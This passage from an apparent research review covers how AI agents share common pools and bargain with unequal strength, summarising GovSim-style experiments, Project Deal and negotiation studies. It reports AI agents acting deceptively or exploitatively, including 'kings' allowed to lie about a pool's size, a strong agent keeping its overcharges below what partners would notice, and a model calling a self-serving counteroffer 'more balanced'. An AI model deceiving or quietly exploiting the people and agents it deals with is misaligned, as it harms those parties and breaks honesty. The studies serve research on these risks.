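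Snijder and colleagues calculated that, in a population of these two extreme types, forced mixing would have halved inequality, from a Gini index of 0.28 with same-type pairs to 0.14 with mixed pairs. But mixing also reduced total earnings, because advantaged people contributed less when paired with disadvantaged ones. The pairing didn't change the productivity of each contribution, which was multiplied by the contributor's own factor whoever the partner was.

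Many outsiders found this acceptable. They said people should contribute most when paired with their own type. They also thought the advantaged member of a mixed pair should receive more of the fund, even if both had contributed everything and luck had determined their types. These views make it harder to use mixed pairs to help the weak.

Advantaged people sometimes cooperate even when they can't choose their partners. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, had people play at least 20 rounds with a fixed partner. When returns rose in proportion to contributions, pairs gained most if the richer player was also the more productive one. These pairs contributed about 70% of their endowments, and inequality was lower after the game than before it. Wang and colleagues note that free partner choice might increase inequality, because productive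 people prefer to deal with each other.

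## When all agents draw on one shared pool

In the partner-choice models, every pair of agents has its own prize. Foley and colleagues assume that agents earn payoffs when they meet, not by holding a territory or foraging alone. A bully that nobody visits therefore loses the prizes it would have won as a host. But a compute queue, a request quota or a fishery is a single pool, and an agent can draw on it without meeting anyone.

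Economists call this kind of shared pool a common-pool resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a resource where keeping users out is costly and each unit one user takes leaves less for the others.

### Five agents and one machine

Suppose a machine offers 100 units of computing time a day to five agents, and each could use more than it gets. One agent submits requests so fast that it takes 60 units, which leaves 10 for each of the others. If the four stop trading and sharing information with it, the machine still processes its requests. Only a change in access to the machine alters the division:

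| | Fast agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 60 | 10 |
| The four refuse to deal with it | 60 | 10 |
| Quota of 30 each | 30 | 17.5 |
| Quota of 20 each | 20 | 20 |
| The operator shuts it out | 0 | 25 |

Rationing in proportion to requests wouldn't necessarily help either. If the fast agent asks for 150 units and the others ask for 25 each, it still gets 60.

Computing time comes back in full every day, so the fast agent harms the others only by leaving them less. In a fishery, one agent can also destroy the stock. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, whatever remains at the end of a month doubles (up to 100 tons), and one agent takes up to 60 tons a month. Even if the other four stop fishing, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, and the bully then takes all of it.

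### When refusal works

Refusing to deal with a bully can influence it only through the part of its payoff that depends on others. Suppose the fast agent needs the others' work to profit from its computing time, and loses a fraction *d* of the value of its units without it. If the four refuse to help, its 60 units are worth only 60(1 − *d*) to it. They could offer to help as long as it takes no more than 20. It does better to accept if 20 is more than 60(1 − *d*), which means that *d* must exceed two thirds. In general, for an agent that can take *T* units when its fair share is *F*, the condition is

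*d* > 1 − *F*/*T*

The more an agent can take, the more it has to depend on the others for their refusal to restrain it. If it could take only 30 units, a *d* above one third would be enough.

*d* is 1 when a bully needs a willing partner to get anything, and 0 when it can use the machine without help. Dividing the machine's time into private holdings of 20 would restore the others' bargaining power, because the fast agent would need somebody's consent to use more than its own 20. A credible threat to shut it out would also work, since it would have to choose between 20 units and none. So refusal protects the weaker agents only if they or the operator can divide the resource or exclude the bully, or if the bully depends heavily enough on the others' cooperation.

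That dependence can be social. *The survival of the conformist* (Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin, 2012) modelled a community with a norm against taking too much from a common pool. In the model, cooperation could last when people cared about their reputations and norm-breakers faced enough social stigma. An agent that never needs the community's goodwill would have no reason to respond to stigma.

Even when the bully depends on others, one agent's refusal may not be enough. Let *d* be 0.8, and suppose that help from any one of the four restores the full value of the fast agent's units. The fast agent would earn 60 with a single helper and 20 by accepting the group's terms, so it could pay a helper up to 40. A helper that accepts such a deal gets its 10 units plus the payment, compared with 20 if all four hold out for the group's terms. Any payment between 10 and 40 therefore leaves both better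 off, while the other three stay at 10. To prevent this, all four must join a boycott, which competition law may restrict. In the pairwise model, by contrast, a visitor gains by avoiding a bully whatever the others do.

*The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) compares the freedom to stay out of a group with the power to keep others out. In its simulations, agents could see candidates' reputations and decide whether to join groups that produced a shared benefit. Cooperation lasted when every member had to approve a newcomer, but not when anyone who wanted to could join. No agents in the model were stronger than others, and a bully already in the group could presumably use the approval rule to block others.

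*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* treats eviction, shunning and ignoring as forms of one sanction. In a shared pool they have different effects, because only eviction stops an agent from drawing on the pool. Eviction also benefits the agents that remain. Without the fast agent, the other four get 25 units each.

### Quotas and rules made by users

A quota of 20 units per agent works without any refusal, but somebody has to measure use, block requests above the limit and know who is asking. If the fast agent can register under three names, the system counts seven users and allows each about 14 units, so the fast agent gets about 43.

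The effect of a quota also depends on how it is set. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, describes an Alpine meadow where villagers may send only as many cows to graze in summer as they can feed in winter. Wealthier villagers can therefore use more of the meadow. A computing quota based on past use or spending would similarly favor agents that already use or spend more, and could formally entitle the fast agent to its 60 units.

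Fixed quotas can also leave time unused when an agent doesn't need its share. Letting agents trade their units solves this, and it turns the pool back into a set of pairwise deals that either side can refuse.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how users set such limits themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* summarises field evidence that many communities have managed irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, pastures and forests for centuries under their own rules. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) lists the principles Ostrom drew from successful cases. They include clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, monitoring, penalties that grow with the seriousness of the offence, and higher authorities' recognition of the users' right to organise.

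Two field studies illustrate what this takes. In the fishery described in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, fishers banned snail fishing in June and July, closed reserves to fishing and required everyone to help with monitoring. They enforced the rules mainly through peer pressure and public shame, which had no legal standing. Such pressure works on members who value their ties to the group, but probably much less on outsiders. *Institutional multiplexity* examined the written rules for shared water points in 21 Namibian communities. Every community's rules included formal penalties, and some communities stated that they would get the police to help exclude people who didn't pay.

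Monitoring may be easier among software agents than among fishers, because a server can log every request. But the agents are less likely than fishers to have the right to organise, since the operator usually decides who has access and on what terms.

### Coalitions of the weak

If no authority will set a limit, the weaker side may have to impose one. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (2001), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that small human societies stayed equal this way. In his account, some people in egalitarian societies would still like to dominate, but the others act together to stop them, with sanctions ranging from ridicule to execution. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", according to a review in American Scientist.

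Sergey Gavrilets's model in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012) explains why a bystander might help a bully's victim. In the model, group members compete for resources and reproductive success, and the strong take from the weak. Under fairly general conditions, every other member benefits from preventing such a transfer, because a bully that wins more resources becomes a stronger competitor. This effect is greatest in small groups. As a result, a tendency to side with victims can evolve and greatly reduce inequality, but only if coalitions are highly effective against bullies.

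Bystanders have a more direct reason to act when the resource is a shared pool. If the four agents force the fast one to cut its take from 60 units to 20, each gains 10. But an agent that stays out of the conflict gains the same 10, so each may prefer to leave the effort to the others.

Coalitions also work only where greater numbers give an advantage. Four people can overpower one stronger person, but four slow agents gain nothing by sending requests together if each already sends them as fast as it can. To benefit from their numbers, they would need a vote or an operator that listens to complaints.

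Foley and colleagues write that partner choice "eliminates the need for others to coordinate in a coalition". Their simulations largely support this for contests within pairs, but the claim doesn't extend to a shared pool. Although people who produce food together can leave a bully out of the next hunt, they can't stop it from drinking at the same water hole. Foley and colleagues note that bullies are a bigger problem when individuals can't choose whom they deal with, and that most earlier work on bullies assumes such conditions. Much of the apparent disagreement with Boehm and Gavrilets therefore reflects different assumptions about where resources come from.

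Foley and colleagues are right that coalitions demand a lot. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* notes that apes sometimes form coalitions that level the hierarchy, but these are usually small and short-lived. It suggests that larger brains helped humans to follow conflicts, attract allies and remember past events. LLM agents can already negotiate in words and keep records, so coordination may be less of an obstacle for them if they can communicate with each other.

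### How groups of equal AI agents use a pool

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that much later work builds on. Five LLM agents share a lake, or an equivalent pasture or river, that follows the same doubling rule as the example above. Each month, they privately choose how much to take, see what everyone took, and talk. Together they can take 50 units from a full pool without shrinking it. The pool collapses if fewer than 5 units remain.

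The best of fifteen models, GPT-4o, sustained the shared resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Many of the other models exhausted it in the first month. Communication between agents reduced overuse by 21%.

Piatti and colleagues also tested a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a fifth joined. The fifth was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 on a scale where 100 means equal gains. The original four had no means of excluding the newcomer, but in one run that went well, they persuaded it to take less.

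Agents can also deplete a shared pool when none of them is a bully. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve and told each to maintain its own electricity supply. The agents couldn't communicate, and none could ask for more than it needed. When requests exceeded the reserve, each agent got the same fraction of what it had asked for. All three models tested preserved the reserve when it could replace what the agents needed. When the agents needed 20% more than the reserve could replace at its fastest, the reserve averaged 39% to 58% below the level at which it recovered fastest.

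The agents could have avoided this by using less electricity at flexible times or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. Removing a bully therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining agents will manage a pool well.

In Huynh, Pham and colleagues' (2026) *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, agents contribute to a pool instead of drawing from it. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. Reaching 120 protects every player, and none can be excluded. A player that contributes less than another has a higher expected payoff whether or not the group reaches 120, unless the catastrophe is certain.

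Across 3,950 games with five models, one player holding back a small amount could make the whole group miss its target. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed 2 per round, and groups made up only of its copies never missed the target. Qwen3-235B tended to contribute 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

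If five players contribute 20 units each and one contributes 18, the group's total of 118 is 2 units short of the target. At *p* = 0.9, the five can then expect to keep 2 units each instead of 20, and the sixth can expect to keep 2.2. The sixth player does better than its partners but much worse than if it had contributed the last 2 units. Huynh and colleagues also simulated a population of six in which agents copied higher earners. Selection favoured Qwen, and at *p* = 0.9 groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In populations of thirty, where agents met in changing groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

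All six players had equal resources and powers, so this experiment doesn't show what a stronger agent would do. Studies of shared pools often exclude differences in strength on purpose. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used the same model for every agent in a GovSim team because differences in capability might themselves lead to deference or exploitation.

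### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four LLM agents more power than the others. The design follows an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in which 280 people played in groups of four. Borah's agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains.

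In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and may take up to $30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In a fourth version, the king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs per cell:

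| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A limit on how much the strongest agent could take was decisive for GPT-5, helped Llama somewhat and made no difference for the two smallest OpenAI models. One reason it didn't help more is that the limit, $30, was too high. Four agents can take a total of $60 from a full pool without shrinking it, or $15 each. If all four took the permitted $30, they would empty the pool in one round. With a limit of $15, a full pool could never shrink, whatever the strongest agent did, though a depleted pool would need a lower limit.

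Kings that emptied the pool early also harmed themselves. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. The king earns $25 by taking it all and $20 by taking only $15. Taking it all gains the king $5 once but loses it about $20 in every later round. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round, when it had no later earnings to lose.

In separate tests, all six models that Borah examined answered at least 92% of questions correctly when choosing between taking as much as possible and a sustainable strategy with a higher total payoff. GPT-4o-mini also chose sustainable amounts in every question of another test, yet its pools collapsed in the first or second round under a king. The weaker agents' judgment could do little to prevent collapse. Across all eleven models in the study, the pool lasted less time where the dominant agent took a larger share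 of what was left.

Every agent in a group ran on the same model, so the boss's and king's advantages came from the rules, not from greater capability. The weaker agents also had no way to talk, punish or form a coalition. The experiment therefore shows how unequal access can affect a pool when weaker agents lack these responses, but it doesn't test whether the responses would help.

### Agents that write their own rules

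Other experiments give AI agents some of Ostrom's tools. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose and vote on norms and monitor one another, and they can punish. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elect a leader whose agenda guides the harvest, but each agent still decides privately how much to take.

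*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the rules binding. Five agents share GovSim's lake, and each needs 7 units of fish per round. They write laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects, and vote. Laws that pass can limit catches, move savings between agents, or exile a member.

When the lake could support everyone, the group lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs if agents had the power to make laws, and in 52.5% if they did not. The evidence for this improvement is modest because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28, enough for only four agents, the rate was 2.5% with laws and zero without.

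The agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm had agents vote on versions of the same law. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. A shared treasury of 100 units helped more than the power to exile did, raising the survival rate under scarcity to 27.5%, mostly with all five agents still in the group.

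These results don't show whether agents would expel a bully. The five agents had equal powers, and the exile laws were mostly a response to a shortage of fish, not to one agent taking too much. But the agents seemed to care about grounds for removal. When Rehm told voters that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided, support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the exiled agent would die reduced support by only 10 points.

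## How large the edge is between AI agents, and whether the weaker side notices

Borah's kings got their power from the rules. Whether one model has a lasting advantage over another under the same rules is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from bargaining. A bargaining agent can't take a prize by force, as a bully does in a hawk-dove contest. It can only negotiate better terms, which the other side is free to refuse.

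### Better models create more and take more

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. More capable agents increased joint gains, but they also extracted more from weaker partners. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models.

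A weaker agent can do better with a strong partner even on unequal terms. If two weak agents produce 8 and split it evenly, each gets 4. If a strong partner raises the total to 10, the weak agent is better off with any share above 40%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

The size of the edge depended on the game. Differences in capability mattered least in treaty bargaining, and giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably improve its terms. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that greater capability stopped bringing steady improvement when the two sides' interests conflicted strongly. Zhang's Princeton thesis of the same title (2026) compares results with a fair benchmark for each game and instead reports some of the strongest signs of exploitation in treaty bargaining, so it is unclear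 how much protection treaties offer. In the thesis's preliminary experiments with more than two agents, the stronger agents could keep their advantage and sometimes increased it, partly through coalitions, so having other agents around doesn't automatically help the weaker side.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports a similar hierarchy in its pairwise results. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than weaker models such as GPT-4.1 mini.

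Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, estimated what a weaker agent would cost its owner. They had nine models, all now old, haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers then compared deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents with deals in which a weaker model took one side:

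| Buyer | Seller | Discount from the retail price | Change in the average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The 2% higher price meant that the GPT-3.5 buyer got only half the discount. The weak seller's loss is also larger than the table suggests, because the table shows the fall in price, not in profit. If the wholesale cost is 70% of the price, a 14% lower price cuts the seller's profit almost in half.

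The choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points between sellers, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points between buyers.

Neither result shows whether weak agents would do better by dealing with each other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, provide figures that allow this comparison. Their agents negotiated the quantity and price of goods that a supplier sells to a retailer, and only the buyer knew how high demand was. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini divided the gains as follows:

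| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |

GPT-5-mini earns about 16% less as a buyer, and 18% less as a seller, when it faces GPT-5.2 instead of a copy of itself. Mixed pairs created about as much total value as same-model pairs, so GPT-5.2 didn't make up for its larger share by creating more value. A GPT-5-mini buyer should therefore refuse GPT-5.2's usual terms if it can find another GPT-5-mini seller and would lose less than about 16% of its earnings there by switching. Liang and Xu gave agents no such alternative, since both sides earned nothing if a negotiation failed.

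For still weaker models, avoiding the strong has a drawback, because they can lose money bargaining with each other. When the three oldest models in the study bargained with copies of themselves, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The three most capable models signed no such contracts.

### Project Deal

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting anyone.

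Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. They rated their results from all four markets before learning that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

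The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an offered item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
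| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price across all markets was $20.05, so each of the two price effects is about an eighth of a typical price. The effect on each side's share of the gains could be much larger. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $15 for an item and the buyer would pay up to $25. At $20, each gains $5. If the price rises by $2.45, the seller gets about three quarters of the total gain. If the seller would accept as little as $5 and the buyer would pay up to $35, the same increase gives the seller only 58%.

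In one case, the same buyer's agent bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. On average, Opus sellers received $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 Anthropic estimated by comparing prices for the same items, so much of it probably reflects differences in the items sold.

People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

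These ratings are weaker evidence than the prices. An average near 4 could come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Still, participants could compare all four results side by side, while somebody using an agent in an ordinary market would see only one.

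Agents in Project Deal could ignore an offer and look for another partner, but the stronger model still kept its edge. This suggests that freedom to choose partners isn't enough to remove such an edge, but Anthropic didn't design the experiment to test that. There was no comparison market in which agents had to deal with an assigned partner, so we can't tell whether partner choice reduced the edge. Many of the goods were also one of a kind, so a buyer who wanted a particular bike could get it from only one seller.

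Partner choice may have helped the stronger agents. Anthropic notes that it didn't control who traded with whom, and that part of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better opportunities. In one case, Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35.

### Why the losing side may stay

Agents in Foley and colleagues' simulations learn from their payoffs whom to avoid, and visiting a bully earns them less than half as much as visiting a host that gives way. A $2.45 difference is much harder to detect in a market where agents trade anything from ping-pong balls to snowboards.

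Suppose the results of deals vary with a standard deviation of $10 for reasons unrelated to the partner. An agent would then need about 130 deals with each of two partners before a $2.45 difference between them reached twice its standard error. In the real market of Project Deal, an average agent made five or six deals in total. Anthropic could detect the effect because it had 782 transactions and could compare prices for the same item across markets. Agents that pooled their records could learn faster, but an agent relying on its own experience would probably never notice the difference.

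A weak agent may therefore keep going back to a partner that takes a little too much, even if better partners are available and switching carries no penalty. A careful strong agent can exploit this by keeping its demands below the level others would notice.

The tactics that produce a bad deal can also look harmless. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) describes opponents whose messages were optimised purely for profit in four economic games. These opponents mostly used ordinary negotiating tactics, such as urgency and plausible constraints, instead of the trick prompts that security tests look for. Their targets sometimes accepted losses they could easily have avoided.

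Zhu and colleagues found that some buyer agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, even though they knew that price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and based its offer on it. The buyers accepted without objecting, although their instructions were to get the lowest price and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

An owner can also make an agent easier to exploit without realising it. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, raised Gemma 4's average negotiating payoff from 6.04 to 7.05. But a measure of how far opponents could exploit it rose from 0.06 to 6.03, because the model learned to concede on every item. An owner who checked only the average payoff would have seen an improvement. A training method designed to limit exploitation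 raised the payoff to 10.93, with an exploitability score of 0.14.

### Whether more information would help

Telling agents more about each other could help the weaker side see what it is losing, but it can also reduce the total gains. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Should Know What?*, where ten recent models exchanged goods, haggled over a single item or took part in small auctions. In the exchanges and auctions, the researchers compared agents that knew the exact figures with agents that knew only how others ranked the goods, or how buyers ranked by value and sellers by cost.

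The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain the agents achieved. Both sides ran on the same model.

| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Exchange | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
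| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the exchanges, exact figures helped models that had been missing good trades. GPT-6 Sol was already finding nearly all of them, so it had little left to gain except a larger share. An agent that knows the other side's values can work out the least the other side should accept. Instead of an offer that gives each side 6, it might make one that gives itself 8 and the other side 2. The other side should still accept, but the total falls from 12 to 10.

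Erdogan and colleagues found that several models made more counteroffers of this kind when agents had exact figures. In markets that gave the second agent more chances to make them, exact figures raised the second GPT-6 Sol agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and reduced the first agent's gain by 22.5%.

The auctions failed for a different reason. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 40. If the buyer bids 65 and the seller asks 55, they trade at 60. But if they know each other's figures, each may expect the other to settle for a small profit, so the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks 70. They then fail to trade and lose a joint gain of 40. Agents couldn't revise their prices in these auctions, so they might lose less in a market that allowed a second attempt.

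More deals don't necessarily mean fairer deals. When two Grok 4.7 agents haggled over a single item for up to six messages, full disclosure raised the agreement rate to 100%, from 80% when they were told only whether a profitable deal existed. But sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they made the first offer and 17.4% when buyers did. The agents had equal ability, so who made the first offer was enough to produce a very unequal split.

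Exact information prevented some mistakes. In 8.9% of single-item negotiations where it had no information about the other side, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal. With full disclosure, it never did. Agents also caught some misleading claims. GPT-5.1 once called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and obtained a more balanced deal.

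The effect also depends on how complicated the negotiation is. Erdogan and colleagues found that good trades were harder to find with ten kinds of goods instead of two, so exact figures increased total gains for nine of the ten models. But when different models met in auctions, all six pairings tested did worse with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

Knowing more about a partner doesn't reliably help an agent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a car sale with ten terms, such as price, delivery and warranty. When only the seller received a list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had a list. The agents understood the lists, but sellers used them to accommodate buyers without getting enough in return. The first price either side proposed predicted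 the final agreement much better than the agents' priorities did.

Agents could instead give the information to a mediator rather than to each other. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, a mediator that knew both sides' exact values and tried to maximize their combined value came close to the largest possible total, in markets where direct negotiation worked better with rankings than with exact values. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports similar success with an AI mediator that interviewed each party in confidence after they had reached a first agreement. Most pairs accepted its proposal, and participants who had a mediator found their agreements fairer and more satisfying.

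Weak agents were not told in any of these experiments what they could get from somebody else, which is what they most need to know before refusing a deal. A buyer who knows that similar bikes sell for $40 can judge an offer to sell one for $65, even with no idea how little the seller would accept. The losses that Erdogan and colleagues found are a reason to be cautious about revealing agents' private limits, but not necessarily about publishing the prices of completed deals.

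### How fixed the ranking is

The models of bullying assume that the same agent wins against everybody. Among AI agents, who wins depends partly on the task and the role. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compared LLMs in five games, including Chicken (the hawk-dove game), and found that larger models weren't reliably better. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) ran a tournament between shippers and carriers in which two models of the same size finished about 1,260 units of profit apart.

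Liang and Xu found a ranking of this mixed kind when the most capable models from three companies bargained with each other. Their figures give the following average shares:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Gemini has an advantage in both roles, which makes it the closest of the three to a bully. Qwen does better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer but much worse as a seller. If agents regularly swap roles, some of these differences cancel out, as they do under a turn-taking convention. But an agent that always sells for the same company would have the same disadvantage in every deal.

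An agent's instructions can matter more than its model. In Liang and Xu's main experiments, prompts set each agent's patience as a discount factor for delay, as in Rubinstein's game, and both agents knew both factors. Across the nine models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, buyers got 71% of the gains when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but only 40% when these were reversed. The experimental conditions explained only about 15% of the total variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

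Changing a prompt is easy, so an advantage that depends on one shouldn't last long. It also may not work outside the experiment, because Liang and Xu's agents had no reason to doubt the other side's stated patience, whereas a real opponent might ignore an unsupported claim that an agent can wait. More patience wasn't always better either. When the principal actually lost little from delay, buyers running on five of the nine models earned more on average if their prompts understated their patience.

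Project Deal also suggests that prompting an agent to bargain harder has little effect. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold items for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what people received or paid. The results may differ from Liang and Xu's because these instructions changed an agent's style, whereas Liang and Xu changed how the agent valued delay.

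Training produces a more durable advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate purchases of household goods, books and other products. Its reward was the share of the available gains it captured. It received nothing if the negotiation failed and a penalty if it exceeded its budget. The model first learned to make very low offers, which often led to deadlock. It then learned to concede when necessary, and finally to start low and talk the seller down over several turns.

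| Buyer | Average reward against the seller used in training | Average reward against GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Trained 30-billion-parameter model | 0.77 | 0.41 |

An owner who can't afford the largest model may therefore be able to catch up by training a smaller one. But some owners can't train a model at all, and those with the strongest models can train theirs too. Liu and colleagues trained only buyers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained seller would gain as much, or what happens when two trained agents meet.

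The trained buyer's success depended on the seller having no other buyer. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it closed only 75% of deals, compared with 91% for a GPT-5.4 buyer. Both buyers closed about 92% of deals with the seller used in training, but Liu and colleagues' figures imply that this seller averaged about 15% of the available gains from the trained buyer and 52% from GPT-5.4. If this seller could choose, it should refuse the trained buyer unless finding a GPT-5.4 buyer used up more than about 70% of what it would gain from that buyer.

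The difference would also be much easier for this seller to spot than for a Haiku user in Project Deal. In one negotiation over a beauty product listed at $70, the trained buyer first offered $10.

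## Experiments in which AI agents choose or leave their partners

In most bargaining experiments, the researchers decide who deals with whom. Fewer experiments let artificial agents avoid, reject or leave their partners. Most of these use the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player is stronger. They can show whether agents use these options against cheats, but they provide only indirect evidence about bullies.

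### Learning agents that pick their partners

*Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises pre-LLM research, from around 1990, in which partner choice could benefit either cooperators or defectors. Which group benefited depended partly on the penalties for having an offer rejected and for not playing.

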